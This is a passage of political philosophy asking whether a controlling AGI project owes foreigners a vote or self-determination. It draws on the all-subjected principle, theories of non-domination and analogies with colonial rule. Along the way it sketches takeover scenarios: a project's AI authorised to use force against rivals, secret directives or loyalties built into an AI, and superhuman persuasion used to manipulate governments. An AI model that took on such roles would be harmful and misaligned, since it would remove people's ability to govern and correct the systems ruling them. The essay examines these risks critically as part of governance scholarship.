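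How many people such laws bind also depends on how one reads them. In a paper in Bowman's collection, Goodin and Arrhenius distinguish a narrow reading from a wide one. A law against training large AI models in the United States can illustrate the difference. On the narrow reading, the law says "if you are in the United States, you have a duty not to train large models", which puts a duty only on people who are there. On the wide reading, it says "everyone has a duty not to train large models if they are in the United States", which puts a duty on all of humanity, although most people fulfil it by being somewhere else.

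The wide reading would give everyone a vote on every law. But a reading that is narrow about both where a law applies and what it covers makes the electorate too small, since only people who drive could vote on a seat belt law for drivers. The closest match to current practice is a mixture, narrow about where a law applies and wide about what it covers. Swedish residents then vote on all purely Swedish laws, including those about driving, and Kenyans vote on none. Goodin and Arrhenius object that this assumes what the principle was supposed to prove. For AGI, the mixture also has a consequence its supporters might not welcome, since it excludes Kenyans only from laws that stop at the border, and a ban written to apply in Kenya would give them a vote.

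Miller replies that laws like the PATRIOT Act do not subject people in the sense that matters. Before reading Goodin, he says, few non-Americans will have known that the United States could charge them with crimes they might commit. In his view, subjection gives people a claim to inclusion when it shapes their lives by opening and protecting some options and closing others.

Valentini's experience weakens this reply. When she lived in Britain she was very unlikely to steal anything, yet British theft law clearly applied to her. If the chance of breaking a law is irrelevant for residents, it is hard to see why it should matter for people abroad. Miller can answer that a resident lives under a whole system of laws, which shapes her life even if she never wants to steal. In earlier work he suggested that outsiders would have a claim if a state applied a significant portion of its laws to them.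 But Goodin and Arrhenius point out that the number of laws is a poor measure, because a few of them may carry the heaviest penalties or forbid what people most want to do.

A controlling project might impose just one rule on the world, a ban on anyone else building AGI. This would subject hardly anyone if subjection is measured by counting laws, but it might subject everyone under Miller's later test, which is whether the rule shapes people's lives. The later test is better, though it brings back some of the questions about effects that the principle was meant to avoid.

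### Borders and the people they keep out

Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, argues for a worldwide demos without relying on unusual criminal laws. His first premise is that democracy requires a state to justify its coercion to everyone it coerces, through a process in which they can take part. His second is that a state's border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens. He concludes that foreigners should have a part in deciding how the state controls its borders, or at least in deciding whether to leave that control to its citizens. He says the all-affected principle would have made his case easier, but he doesn't need it.

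The second premise may seem false of a Zambian who has never thought of moving to America. Abizadeh's answer is that somebody can be subject to coercion without its changing what she does. He gives conditions for this, which are easier to follow with an example. Suppose a project threatens to imprison a Kenyan engineer if she trains a rival system. The threat subjects her to coercion if:

1. the project tells her that it will imprison her if she trains the system;
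2. she believes that training it and going to prison would be worse than doing neither;
3. the project makes the threat because it expects this to give her a reason not to train the system;
4. she believes that the project can carry out the threat and would do so.

These conditions are enough to subject her to coercion when the threat involves physical force against her, as imprisonment does. The threat *actually* coerces her only if she refrains from training the system partly to avoid prison. The same distinction applies to border controls. Guards stop some migrants, the threat of punishment deters others, some get across anyway, and many people never want to come. Abizadeh holds that all four groups are subject to coercion and that the state owes each a democratic justification.

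He bases this on the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of autonomy. An autonomous person needs the mental capacity to form her own plans, an adequate range of worthwhile options, and independence from the will of others. Coercion always invades her independence, even when it leaves her mental capacity intact and her options adequate. Abizadeh uses the range of options to decide how large a say each person should have. Foreigners who need entry to have an adequate range of options get much stronger rights of participation than those for whom entry is worth little, who get the weakest.

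Miller, in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010), replied that preventing someone from doing a thing differs from coercing her. Coercion makes a person do something in particular, while prevention closes off one course of action and leaves the others open, as *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration* (Mendoza 2020) summarises the view. If Jane tells Peter she will join him for dinner anywhere except one Thai restaurant, she rules out a course of action, but nobody would say she has invaded his autonomy. Miller accepts that prevention can undermine autonomy if the options left are inadequate. He thinks border controls usually leave enough options, so they may restrict foreigners' freedom without giving them a right to take part.

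Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, responds with a modified example in which Jane threatens to kill Peter if he goes to the Thai restaurant. She coerces him even though every other restaurant in town is open. He also describes a contented servant whose kind master gives her everything she wants but would have her beaten if she tried to leave. She is not independent, even though she does not want to leave.

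Abizadeh's more damaging point is that a law against murder also prevents one act and leaves nearly everything else open. If prevention needs no democratic justification, a state could deny people a vote on its laws against murder and theft, and on many others. Miller himself had argued in 1989 that people who avoid a penalty by obeying the law have still been coerced. Abizadeh seems right that preventive laws can be coercive, though Miller's concern with the options that remain still helps in judging how serious the coercion is.

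### Three stages of a controlling project

A project might pass through three stages: competition, when it is one developer among several; enforcement, when it blocks rivals' training and makes trade depend on compliance; and control, when it is too strong for anyone to resist. Whether outsiders become its subjects depends on both the stage and what counts as subjection.

| Stage | Legally bound | Coerced | Under command |
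|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Only by host-nation laws that reach abroad | By threats in those laws, for Abizadeh; usually not, for Miller | No |
| Enforcement | Yes, if the ban is a law | Yes, if force backs the ban; if only trade does, it depends on the alternatives | Governments, and their citizens through them |
| Control | Only if the project makes laws | Yes, if it authorises force against anyone who resists | Yes, if it gives orders |

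During *competition*, a company can bind its staff and customers by contract, but it has no authority over a woman in Nairobi who has never used its products. The host nation might make it a crime for anyone in the world to steal the company's model weights. She could then claim a say in that law, if Goodin is right, but not in whether the company should train its next model.

Even the people whom a safety law protects may have no claim to a vote on it. Goodin and Arrhenius note that a law against pollution binds people who might pollute a river, not people who drink from it. Similarly, an AGI safety law binds developers. On the narrow reading, an AI company's engineers could vote on how much risk they may take, while the people their system might kill could not. The mixed reading would include ordinary Americans, but only for the odd reason that any of them might one day run an AI laboratory,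 not because the system might kill them.

*Enforcement* could take the form of a law, and a law claiming worldwide jurisdiction would legally bind everyone. But the project could also destroy rival data centres without passing a law, which would legally bind nobody abroad. Goodin and Arrhenius raise the same difficulty about a decision to go to war, which exposes people to great danger without enacting a law. If only legal duties counted, a project could avoid having subjects by acting lawlessly, so the legal sense of subjection cannot be enough by itself.

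Coercion covers more of these cases. Threatening to shoot or imprison foreign engineers meets Abizadeh's conditions for coercion. A computer attack that disables an unstaffed data centre is a less clear case. He defines physical force as force on a person's body or on the space in which she can move, but he allows that other acts that remove people's options in advance may also count. Threatening to stop selling medicine involves no physical force either, but both he and Miller would call it coercive if it left people without adequate options. A country with a strong drug industry might treat the threat as hard bargaining, while one that got all its medicine from the project would have to comply.

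The project would probably address such threats to governments. Suppose it threatens to withhold medicine unless Kenya bans AGI research, and Kenya's parliament complies. Kenyans would be obeying a Kenyan law made by representatives they elected, so under a purely formal test they would not be subject to any foreign body. A better test is whose commands people in fact obey. Under that test, Kenyans would be subject to the project, because it decided what the law had to contain and parliament passed the order on to them.

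In *control*, the project might authorise its AI systems to use force against anyone who tried to build a rival. Abizadeh would count everyone as subject to this, including people who would never try. He also holds that a secret directive to use force subjects people to coercion as much as a published law does, because agents are watching them and ready to act. The project would therefore still have subjects if it hid this instruction in a confidential part of its AI's constitution.

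*Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* argues for a stricter test, under which coercion needs democratic legitimation only for people who are subject to it involuntarily and indefinitely. A tourist, who chose to come and can go home, has no claim to vote. A ban might be too temporary to qualify while it is being enforced. But people under a project with worldwide control could not leave, and nobody could force the project to set an end date, so they would meet even this test.

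Some forms of control fit none of the three senses. Forethought mentions persuasion as one way to stop others from developing superintelligence. If the project skilfully manipulated a government, that government would receive no threat or order. Raz's idea of independence requires freedom from manipulation as well as coercion, so the reason behind the principle applies even where its usual definitions do not. That reason also applies if the project has power over Kenya but has not used it, since Miller thinks a vote helps to guard against this kind of domination. The all-subjected principle works better if subjection includes living under a standing power that one cannot resist.

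### Is a ban on building AGI coercion?

A host government could describe a ban on foreign AGI projects as mere prevention, since it stops people only from training an AGI, which hardly anyone could afford, and leaves them free to do everything else. For Abizadeh, that description would not matter if force backed the ban. But the ban may count as more than prevention even by Miller's standards.

One reason is that the project would have to check compliance with a ban. It would need to know who owned large numbers of chips and what they were using them for, so it might require governments to keep registers, submit reports and admit inspectors. These are orders to do particular things, and Miller accepts that such orders are coercive when backed by threats of punishment.

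The other reason is that a ban on a single act can leave people with few options. If one family in a village forbids everyone else to dig a well, it prohibits only one act, and most villagers may have had no plans to dig. But if the other sources dry up, everyone has to buy water from that family on its terms. A ban on AGI could have the same effect if the project went on building while others had to stop. Other countries would lose the chance to make their own systems and, with it, much of their ability to refuse the project's terms for medicine, trade or defence.

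A ban that also bound the project would be more like a law against keeping explosives in an apartment block, because nobody would have sole control of something others need. It would still restrict people, and on Abizadeh's view they should still have a part in making it, but it would not leave them dependent on whoever enforced it.

The host might reply that it is defending itself. Valentini observes that the police may remove an intruder from her apartment without first giving him a vote. If a reckless foreign laboratory were hours away from starting a system likely to kill everyone, waiting for a referendum would be absurd. Miller, who wants states to stop making most laws that apply abroad, also makes an exception for self-defence against an imminent attack.

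Abizadeh answers the case of the intruder by saying that nobody has to justify each removal democratically, but people should have a say in the general laws on property and the use of force. Stopping the reckless laboratory resembles a single removal, but a permanent rule about who may build AGI is a general law, even if its author calls it self-defence. Self-defence is an even weaker excuse for a project that is taking the same risk with its own system.

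### Subjects too late

Suppose the host nation accepts the all-subjected principle and promises a vote to everyone whom the project subjects. While the project is still competing with rivals, the nation truthfully says that the project has given Kenyans no orders and made no threats against them, so they have no vote on whether to build AGI. The project builds it and later becomes able to disable any rival. Kenyans are now its subjects and receive their votes, but the project no longer has to respect the result. On Forethought's account, the move from AGI to a decisive advantage could be quick, so Kenyans might have little time in which they both have a claim to a vote and can enforce it.

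Goodin and Arrhenius define the subjects of a proposed law as the people who would be subject to it if it passed. This solves part of the problem, because everyone whom a worldwide ban on training would bind could vote on it before it took effect. But the decision to build AGI doesn't bind any outsider, even after the project has carried it out; it only puts somebody in a position to bind them later.

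One could relax the principle to include people who will become subjects in future. Goodin and Arrhenius show that the number of people who qualify then depends greatly on how soon and how certainly this has to happen. Far fewer people qualify than vote today if it must be immediate and certain, but far more do if "sooner or later, with some likelihood" is enough.

Goodin and Arrhenius compare an Australian who might move to Sweden with a 17-year-old American who must register for the military draft when he turns 18. The Australian can avoid Swedish law by staying away. They liken him to a man who knowingly builds his house beside a smoky factory and therefore has no claim for the damage. The American will become subject to the draft law simply by living to 18.

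The woman in Nairobi is in the same position as the young American and the resident whose house was there before the factory. The project can gain power over her without her moving, signing a contract or buying a product.

The comparison is weaker on certainty, since a 17-year-old will almost surely turn 18, whereas nobody knows whether an AGI project will gain control. But requiring certainty seems too strict. American law lets the president declare a disaster area, whose residents then become eligible for federal aid. Nobody knows where the next disaster will strike, and Goodin and Arrhenius think it is more reasonable to let everyone who might come under that law vote on it than to let no one vote.

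A looser principle might therefore include anyone whom a decision could foreseeably bring under another's power without her choosing it. As stated, this is too broad. Every new tank gives a country slightly more power to coerce its neighbours, but few people think the neighbours should vote on each one. A sensible limit would be to count only decisions with a serious chance of creating a power that nobody could later resist, since people who become subject to a lesser power can usually still press for a say. Few decisions besides building AGI would meet this condition.

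This repair gives up much of what made the principle distinctive. It includes the woman in Nairobi because the decision puts her future independence at risk, which is close to saying that the decision affects one of her vital interests. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) draw a similar conclusion about the principle in general: they suggest treating subjection as one especially important way of being affected, and say that the all-affected principle has to supplement the all-subjected principle in any case.

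### Two principles for different functions

The political theorist Eva Erman would keep the principles separate and use both, arguing that they are compatible because they serve different values. In her view, a version of the all-affected principle promotes procedural fairness and applies to decision-making generally, while a version of the all-subjected principle promotes political autonomy and applies to coercive decisions.

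This division fits a controlling project fairly well. Outsiders could appeal to fairness when the project decides whether to build AGI or whether to sell a malaria cure in Africa, even if neither decision coerces them. They could appeal to autonomy when the project enforces a ban on rivals or decides the political order.

Erman's view doesn't remove the timing problem, however. If being affected entitled outsiders only to a hearing, while being subjected entitled them to a vote, they would have the weaker claim when the project decided whether to build AGI and the stronger one after it had taken control. Applying both principles to AGI therefore makes sense only if fairness to the affected can sometimes require a vote or a veto. The case for requiring one is strongest for the decision to build, because it puts everyone's life at risk and could determine whether any later vote counts.

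## The self-determination of excluded peoples

Suppose every adult in the world gets an equal vote on what a controlling project does, so a woman in Nairobi has as much say as an engineer in California. A majority then votes to dissolve Kenya's parliament and run the country from elsewhere. Kenyans cast less than 1% of the votes, so they can't stop it, even though every Kenyan adult could vote.

The political theorist Anna Stilz argues that votes alone cannot protect a people's self-determination, meaning its collective standing to govern its own affairs and choose its political future. In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), she imagines that the United States annexed the part of Germany it occupied in 1945 and then held a referendum in which Americans and Germans had equal votes. A majority made up almost entirely of Americans approved. The annexation still seems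 illegitimate, even though every German had a vote. Some real empires gave the peoples they ruled a degree of representation. Stilz's *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (2015) notes that Ireland elected members of the British parliament after the union of 1801, and that France gave adult Algerians full citizenship with the vote in the 1950s. Ireland and Algeria still fought for independence, and many people elsewhere thought their cause was just.

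An excluded country could therefore object to a controlling project even if all its citizens had a vote in the project's decisions. If the project really left the country alone, the country could also have less to object to than its citizens' lack of votes suggests.

### What the law protects

Article 1(2) of the United Nations Charter commits the organisation to "respect for the principle of equal rights and self-determination of peoples". In 1966 the UN adopted two human rights covenants, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights. Their shared first article gives all peoples the right to determine their political status freely, to pursue their own economic, social and cultural development, and to dispose of their natural wealth. It also forbids depriving them of their means of subsistence. The Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 12* (1984) calls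 self-determination an essential condition for protecting individual human rights.

If a controlling project annexed Kenya, it would plainly violate Kenyans' right to self-determination. If it forbade Kenyans from using AI in their own economy, they could argue that it was blocking their economic development. But the right doesn't include a vote in another country's decisions, and neither the Charter nor the covenants forbid a state from becoming so strong that others cannot resist it.

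The history of the right helps to explain this gap. Stilz quotes the jurist Antonio Cassese, according to whom colonised peoples relied on it as a legal entitlement to independence. United Nations reporting on the right still covers matters such as the use of mercenaries and the claims of the Palestinian people. The law usually targets a foreign power that occupies or administers a territory, whereas a controlling project might never send anyone to Kenya. The covenants also bind states, so if a company ran the project, Kenya would have to complain about the host nation's failure to restrain it. Even then, a people has little chance of bringing a case itself, because the covenants' complaint procedures are mainly for individuals.

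### A generous project

Suppose a controlling project in the United States treats Kenya very well. The project's systems cure malaria, run the power grid and design new factories, and within twenty years the average Kenyan is rich. Kenya's parliament still sits and its elections are free. The project promises in writing to respect the country's borders. But it keeps its systems in its own data centres, it could disable Kenya's army in an afternoon, and it can withdraw the medicine, the electricity and the promise whenever it likes.

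Kenya is still mostly self-determining on the most familiar account of self-determination, which the political theorist Iris Marion Young (2005) calls *non-interference* in *Self-determination as non-domination*. On this account, a people is self-determining if it controls a sphere in which outsiders have no authority. Kenya's parliament still controls the budget and the army, and could vote to disconnect the project's systems. The project would be interfering if it banned Kenya from building its own AGI. Otherwise, Kenyans have little to complain about on this account so long as the project keeps its promise.

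Young thinks this account assumes peoples are far more separate than they are. The United States seldom interferes in Mexico's internal affairs, she argues, but it constrains what Mexico's government and businesses can do, because the two economies depend on each other and the United States is much stronger. She proposes *non-domination* instead. A self-determining people sets its own goals and pursues them without living at the mercy of others. Outsiders should normally not interfere. But peoples whose actions affect one another also need common institutions, in which they have equal status, to settle disputes and deal with shared problems.

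On this view, Kenya's difficulty is that it receives its wealth as a favour, on terms only the project can change. The money itself is not the problem, since Young says that non-domination requires support for weak or poor peoples, so that they can govern themselves and negotiate with stronger ones. She points out that many indigenous peoples ask for both self-government and public money to pay for it, and she sees no contradiction in this.

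The philosopher Philip Pettit (2016) gives a more exact definition of domination in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, where one party dominates another in a choice to the extent that it can deliberately interfere with the options without the other's permission or control. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or deceiving someone about it. At the extreme, the stronger party can interfere without loss, difficulty or opposition. A decisive advantage would put a controlling project in roughly that position. Pettit holds that no people should be subject to such power, whether held by a state, an international agency or a multinational corporation. Kenya would therefore have the same complaint against a company as against the American government.

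If the project threatened to withdraw the medicine unless parliament repealed a law, it would be attaching a penalty to keeping the law. That is interference on Pettit's definition, even if simply withdrawing a gift is not. Young's idea of domination is broader, since it includes setting the conditions under which a weaker party has to act.

### A promise that the project can break

A written promise to respect Kenya's borders changes very little on the non-domination account. For Pettit, freedom has to survive a change in other people's wishes. In his example, a benevolent colonial government protects its subjects well but still dominates them, because nothing forces it to keep protecting them.

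Promises between states are usually more reliable than the project's would be because, as Pettit notes, a state that makes a pledge exposes itself to complaint and sanction if it fails to keep it. If a controlling project broke a promise to Kenya, Kenya could complain, but no one could impose sanctions on the project.

This matters even if the project never breaks its word. Suppose Kenya's parliament considers a tax on the project's local profits. The project has said nothing about the tax, but several members remember that the project runs the hospitals, and they quietly drop the bill. No observer could point to an act of interference, but parliament has given up a decision that belonged to it. By Pettit's test, a person is free if she can look others in the eye without fear or deference, and these members cannot.

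A promise would do more for Kenya if somebody other than the project could enforce it. A foreign supplier might be able to cut off the project's chips, or the systems might be unable to use force without the agreement of people the project did not appoint. If Kenya had its own copy of the medical systems, the project would lose its power over the hospitals, though not over the army.

A critic may answer that small states already live this way. Many could not survive a week of war with a larger neighbour, and some sell most of their exports to a single country that could close its market. Yet they have parliaments and seats at the United Nations, and most people call them self-determining. If Kenya isn't self-determining under the generous project, perhaps these states aren't either.

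Young and Pettit could accept most of this. Young offers Mexico as an example of domination, not of an acceptable arrangement, and Pettit admits that the world falls far short of his ideals. Existing domination does not justify adding to it. But the critic's comparative argument is harder to answer. A small country beside an aggressive neighbour might be safer under one generous project than it is today, and its people might reasonably prefer that.

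The comparison fails because Kenya would be much less able to resist a controlling project than small states are to resist great powers today. A great power that bullies a small state may lose trade, annoy its allies and push the small state towards a rival. Governments that dislike one lender or arms supplier can often find another. These risks and alternatives limit domination without ending it. A controlling project would have no rival for Kenya to turn to, and it might keep its lead permanently, whereas great powers have so far declined sooner or later. Kenya would therefore be dominated almost completely.

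Calling the project generous can mislead. *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness*, a paper on hierarchy among states, warns that calling a powerful state benevolent because others largely consent to its leadership can obscure its coercion. Calling the state coercive can likewise obscure the others' consent. Kenyans might be sincerely grateful to the project and still be unable to refuse it anything.

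Many outsiders live under governments that don't represent them, and Pettit thinks that only representative states have a valid claim against domination from abroad. *The Domination of States* argues against this restriction, on the grounds that whoever dominates a state, representative or not, also dominates its people's basic power to constitute a political order of their own. This seems right for a controlling project. People living under a dictator can hope to overthrow him and decide what replaces him, but if a project controlled the dictator, they would also need the project's permission.

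### Beneficiaries and authors

Stilz approaches self-determination through people's relationship to their own institutions. People are "takers", who need institutions to protect their safety and rights, but they are also "makers", who have an interest in creating and sustaining those institutions together. On her account, a people is self-determining if two conditions hold:

- Its institutions protect basic rights, including personal security, subsistence and the freedom to form and express political opinions.
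- Most of its members actually affirm their political cooperation with one another.

Stilz illustrates the second condition with a remark attributed to Albert Einstein, that he regarded his state much as he would a life insurance company. Someone with that attitude would not mind if another company took over the policy. Similarly, a tourist in Brazil might not care if Argentina annexed the country, provided the courts kept working. Most Brazilians would care a great deal, because they sustain the state together and think of it as theirs.

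The generous project may fail this test even though Kenyans still have their parliament and may be as attached to it as ever, because parliament may no longer make the decisions that shape the country. If the project's systems plan the power supply, choose which diseases to treat and determine which industries can survive, Kenyans will have made fewer and fewer of the arrangements they live under, even if they live well.

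AI companies already tend to describe the poor in this role. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two 2024 essays by the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. People suffering from disease and poverty in the developing world feature prominently in both as beneficiaries of AGI, but take no part in defining the future it will bring. Two essays are thin evidence of how either company would govern, but they do show how easily a plan to help people can leave them no part in making it.

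Kenyans might eventually come to endorse the project. Stilz cites Hawaii, where American plantation owners overthrew the monarchy in 1893 and the United States annexed the islands five years later. Discrimination gradually declined, and more than nine in ten voters later supported statehood. Stilz concludes that this removed any case for restoring independence. That conclusion seems hasty, because native Hawaiians were by then a minority of the islands' population and the ballot did not offer independence. A vote in Kenya on whether to join the project or remain merely dependent on it would also leave out the option of independence.

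Stilz says that endorsement carries no weight if it comes from fear or indoctrination. This condition would be hard to meet under AGI, because a project that could persuade better than any human campaigner might win 95% of the vote without threatening anyone. A poll run by the project would therefore be poor evidence that Kenyans had freely agreed.

Stilz does not require full democracy either. In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, she allows that a people could be self-determining under a monarch they freely accept, but only if they can revoke his authority, for example through a procedure for amending the constitution. The generous project fails this condition because Kenyans cannot end its power over them, although it can end its commitments to Kenya. Being free to praise or criticise the arrangement would not give them that ability.

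The same problem affects the choice of values for the AI. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, looks for fair principles that people could endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements. If the project found such principles, Kenyans might endorse all of them but still have had no part in choosing them and no power to change them later.

### The comparison with mild colonial rule

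Colonial powers often claimed to govern for their subjects' benefit, and some reformers took the claim seriously. In 1919 the League of Nations set up mandates, under which colonial powers were supposed to rule certain territories in the inhabitants' interest. Stilz describes how a commission required annual reports and publicised abuses. Former colonial administrators often sat on the commission. The reformers wanted better rule but did not question the colonies' lack of self-government. A controlling project could likewise publish reports on its treatment of Kenya, have former employees review them, and correct abuses without giving up any of its power.

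The philosopher Lea Ypi, in *What's Wrong with Colonialism*, argues that even benign colonial rule wrongs a people, because it denies them equal and reciprocal terms of political association. The terms can be unequal in how the association begins or in how it operates afterwards. Ypi thinks that terms one side could impose by force are not really an offer, even if they are good. If the project asked Kenya to accept its protection but could take control anyway, Kenya's agreement would be little evidence of free consent.

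Ypi adds that many colonial agreements exploited dependence or misunderstanding. For example, Europeans introduced guns and then bargained with peoples who had come to need them against armed neighbours. In the English text of the Treaty of Waitangi, Maori chiefs ceded sovereignty to Queen Victoria, but in the Maori text they ceded only "government" and kept the full exercise of their chieftainship. A project could have a similar advantage over Kenya if its AI drafted a long agreement and Kenya's lawyers had to rely on the same AI to understand it.

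Valentini doubts the all-affected and all-subjected principles, as discussed earlier, and also doubts that Ypi has found a wrong distinctive to colonialism. In *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism*, Valentini imagines that Sweden peacefully takes over Canada without asking, governs it justly and gives Canadians equal political rights. The takeover seems wrong, which raises the question of whom it wrongs.

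One answer is that Swedish rule wrongs each Canadian who has not consented to it. But most citizens of ordinary democracies never consented to their governments either, so Sweden's government would wrong Swedes in the same way. The other answer is that Swedish rule wrongs Canada as a collective. Valentini objects that collectives matter only because they serve people's legitimate interests. Otherwise, removing a tyrannical government against its will would wrong the collective even if its subjects welcomed the change. She concludes that colonialism was wrong for many reasons, including murder, exploitation and racism, but that the procedural wrong Ypi describes either doesn't exist or almost never occurred in real colonies.

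Her argument supports a controlling project less than it might seem to. She suggests that the Swedish takeover may strike people as wrong because real takeovers are usually violent and predatory, so a blanket rule against them is the best policy. There is a strong reason to apply that rule to AGI, since outsiders cannot know beforehand whether a project will behave like her imaginary Sweden, and they may be unable to correct a mistake.

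Valentini also considers what might make the takeover itself wrong. She finds Stilz's "maker" interest promising. Another possibility is that ignoring a community's accepted way of making decisions disrespects its members, much as skipping a queue in Britain disrespects the people waiting. On either explanation, even the gentlest takeover of a reasonably just Kenya would be wrong, but it is unclear whether taking over a tyranny would be.

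Philosophers still disagree about what is fundamentally wrong with colonialism. Ritwik Agrawal and Allen Buchanan argue that it denies autonomy to the colonised. In reply, *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism* (2026) distinguishes colonialism's most fundamental wrong from what makes colonialism wrong as such. The generous project mainly raises the second question, because the example leaves out the violence and theft that made most colonial rule so terrible.

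The accounts disagree about what Kenya has lost:

| Account | Control over defence and the economy | Power to refuse the technology | Part in setting the world's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interference | Kept until the project interferes | Kept if the project does not punish refusal | No claim, unless the rules apply inside Kenya |
| Non-domination | Lost, because the project can override Kenya at will | Lost in practice if Kenya depends on the project | A claim to joint decisions on shared problems |
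| Endorsement of shared institutions | Lost if Kenyans no longer shape the main decisions | Lost if they cannot end an arrangement they reject | A limited claim, mainly where justice requires global rules |
| Equal terms of association | Lost if the project dictates the terms | Lost if the project could impose its offer anyway | An equal part in making any common rules |

On the non-domination account, refusing the technology would not restore Kenya's independence, because the project could still disable its army. Refusing might even make Kenya weaker, as countries that accepted the technology grew richer.

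### The host nation's own claim

Americans are also a people, so if Kenyans may run Kenya without American votes, Americans should be able to fund research, build data centres and license new products without Kenyan votes. Stilz defends this kind of freedom for groups as well as individuals. Harvard's rejection of 35,315 applicants in 2016 affected their lives, but she thinks the choice was Harvard's alone so long as it did not discriminate unjustly. If the Navajo Nation considers teaching in its own language, English teachers and textbook sellers elsewhere have a stake in the decision, but the Navajo should make it.

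Much AI policy fits this pattern. Americans can decide whether to subsidise AI research, use AI tutors in their schools or tax AI companies, even though each choice affects foreign competitors. If the whole world voted on such matters, Americans would lose the same control over their own affairs that Kenyans want to keep.

Stilz holds that this right does not allow a people to make decisions that significantly harm others or threaten their essential rights. Running a substantial risk of human extinction exceeds that limit, so the host cannot defend it as a domestic matter. But Stilz does not conclude that everyone at risk must have a vote. In one of her examples, Peru's factories pollute Bolivia. If 30 million Peruvians and 10 million Bolivians voted together, the Peruvians could outvote the Bolivians, and an international commission might protect the Bolivians better.

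With an American AGI project, the numbers are reversed, and Americans would be the ones worrying about being outvoted. That is a reason to limit the vote to decisions that endanger outsiders and leave American schools and taxes to Americans. A commission could still be useful for technical questions such as the size of the risk.

In *The All-Affected Principle and Labor Rights*, the philosopher Carol Gould (2024) argues that outsiders should have democratic input whenever a decision may seriously affect their ability to fulfil their basic human rights. Decision-makers have to hear from them, not just imagine their interests. If outsiders are likely to be more affected than the people deciding, some may need full participation or representation. Young would also give outsiders a right to negotiate with a people whose actions they believe harm them. These views support at least a formal negotiation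 with other countries before the host decides to build AGI, and a briefing afterwards would not be enough.

The generous project is a harder case because it may gain control without hurting anyone, so its host might claim to have stayed within its rights. That defence assumes that self-determination is important enough to outweigh many of the interests foreigners have in the host's decisions. If it is, the host must accept that taking self-determination away from more than 190 other countries is a serious harm, even if they all become rich. This suggests that the host's right to develop AGI ends where doing so would give it the power to override other peoples at will.

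As with subjection, the limit should cover only decisions with a serious chance of creating a power that nobody could later resist. Nuclear weapons gave a few states enormous power over others, and foreigners had no vote on the matter. But several states acquired them, and even the strongest has to worry about retaliation, whereas a project with a decisive advantage in AGI would not.

The host's claim is also a reason not to ban foreign projects. If Americans may develop AGI without giving Kenyans a vote, Kenyans may do the same without consulting American voters. To justify stopping them, the host has to argue that their project would endanger others. That may be true, but outsiders can use the same argument to restrict the American project.

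A company is not a people, so it cannot make the host's claim in its own right. It may have some freedom to run its own affairs, as Harvard does, but choosing students is very different from governing foreigners. It could argue that American voters had authorised its work. Fung and Gray ask, in their geoengineering case, what would follow if a well-governed United States fully supported the billionaire's gun. Public support would make the shot a national decision, but the countries hit by the storms would have the same complaint.

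The project would lose even that authorisation if it stopped answering to American voters. Congress might continue to sit, as Kenya's parliament does in the generous case, while the project decided which of Congress's laws to respect. Americans would then also have lost their self-determination, so the project could no longer invoke it to justify excluding everyone else.

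## Arguments for keeping membership small

Some arguments for a small membership deny that the project owes outsiders a say, or an equal one. Others grant that outsiders have a claim to a say but hold that something more important outweighs it, such as the danger of tyranny. The project can disregard outsiders who have no claim, but if their claim is only outweighed, it still owes them as much of a say as it can safely give, and the rest once the danger has passed.

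The most developed case for restricted membership is Forethought's argument for a coalition of democracies instead of a worldwide democracy. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a forum version of Forethought's note, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) name eight likely members. The United States leads in AI. Canada, Britain and Australia are its close security allies, and the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea are critical to the supply of advanced chips. Together these countries have roughly 750 million people, a little over 9% of humanity. MacAskill and Hadshar hold their conclusions weakly, and argue only that such a coalition is more attractive if an AGI project might become a world government.

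### What the United States would accept

A worldwide democracy would require the United States to give up a great deal of power, and Forethought doubts that the US would agree. Outsiders who pushed hard for one might end up with no multilateral project. The US government might then build AGI alone, and a project under one government could more easily become an autocracy. According to *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, Forethought has studied the coalition mainly as a safer alternative to a US-only project, not necessarily as the ideal.

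Suppose that a campaign for worldwide control has a 2% chance of success and a campaign for control by a coalition has a 30% chance, and that the United States keeps sole control if either fails. A Kenyan should then back the coalition if it would bring her more than a fifteenth of the improvement over sole American control that worldwide control would. This argument is about how she can gain something from her claim to inclusion, and it accepts that the claim is valid.

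Sole American control would be bad for outsiders. In its earlier note on a single Western project, Forethought points out that fewer independent experts would be able to expose misconduct, and that it would probably be easier to give the AI a secret loyalty to a particular person or group. But sole American control may not be the only alternative. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* also lists regulated private enterprise among the main ones. If a bid for worldwide control failed, the companies might keep competing, which Forethought tentatively prefers to a merger in the earlier note. Asking for worldwide control would then be less dangerous than the argument assumes.

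The force of a feasibility argument also depends on who makes it. An adviser to the Kenyan government can reasonably treat American refusal as a fact to plan around, but the American government cannot use its own refusal as a justification, just as a factory owner cannot defend his pollution by saying that he will never agree to install a filter. The Netherlands is on the list of likely members because the project needs Dutch equipment, and Kenya is not because the project needs nothing from it. This difference explains the exclusion of Kenyans but does not justify it.

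Excluding countries also creates risks, as Forethought acknowledges. Countries that expect to live under somebody else's world government might steal the model's weights, take shortcuts on safety to catch up, or bomb data centres. Forethought therefore wants non-members to receive major benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. Like the promise to respect Kenya's borders, such assurances would mean little unless outsiders had some power to enforce them. So the argument from feasibility supports giving outsiders the largest say the United States would tolerate, even if that falls far short of an equal vote.

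### Voters who approve of strong leaders

Forethought also fears that a worldwide democracy might choose authoritarian rule. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the likely member countries.

The data come from Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024). Between February and May 2023, Pew asked 30,861 adults whether various systems would be a good way of governing their country, including one in which "a strong leader can make decisions without interference from parliament or the courts" and one in which "the military rules the country". Pew counted anyone who approved of at least one of these two as a supporter of authoritarianism.

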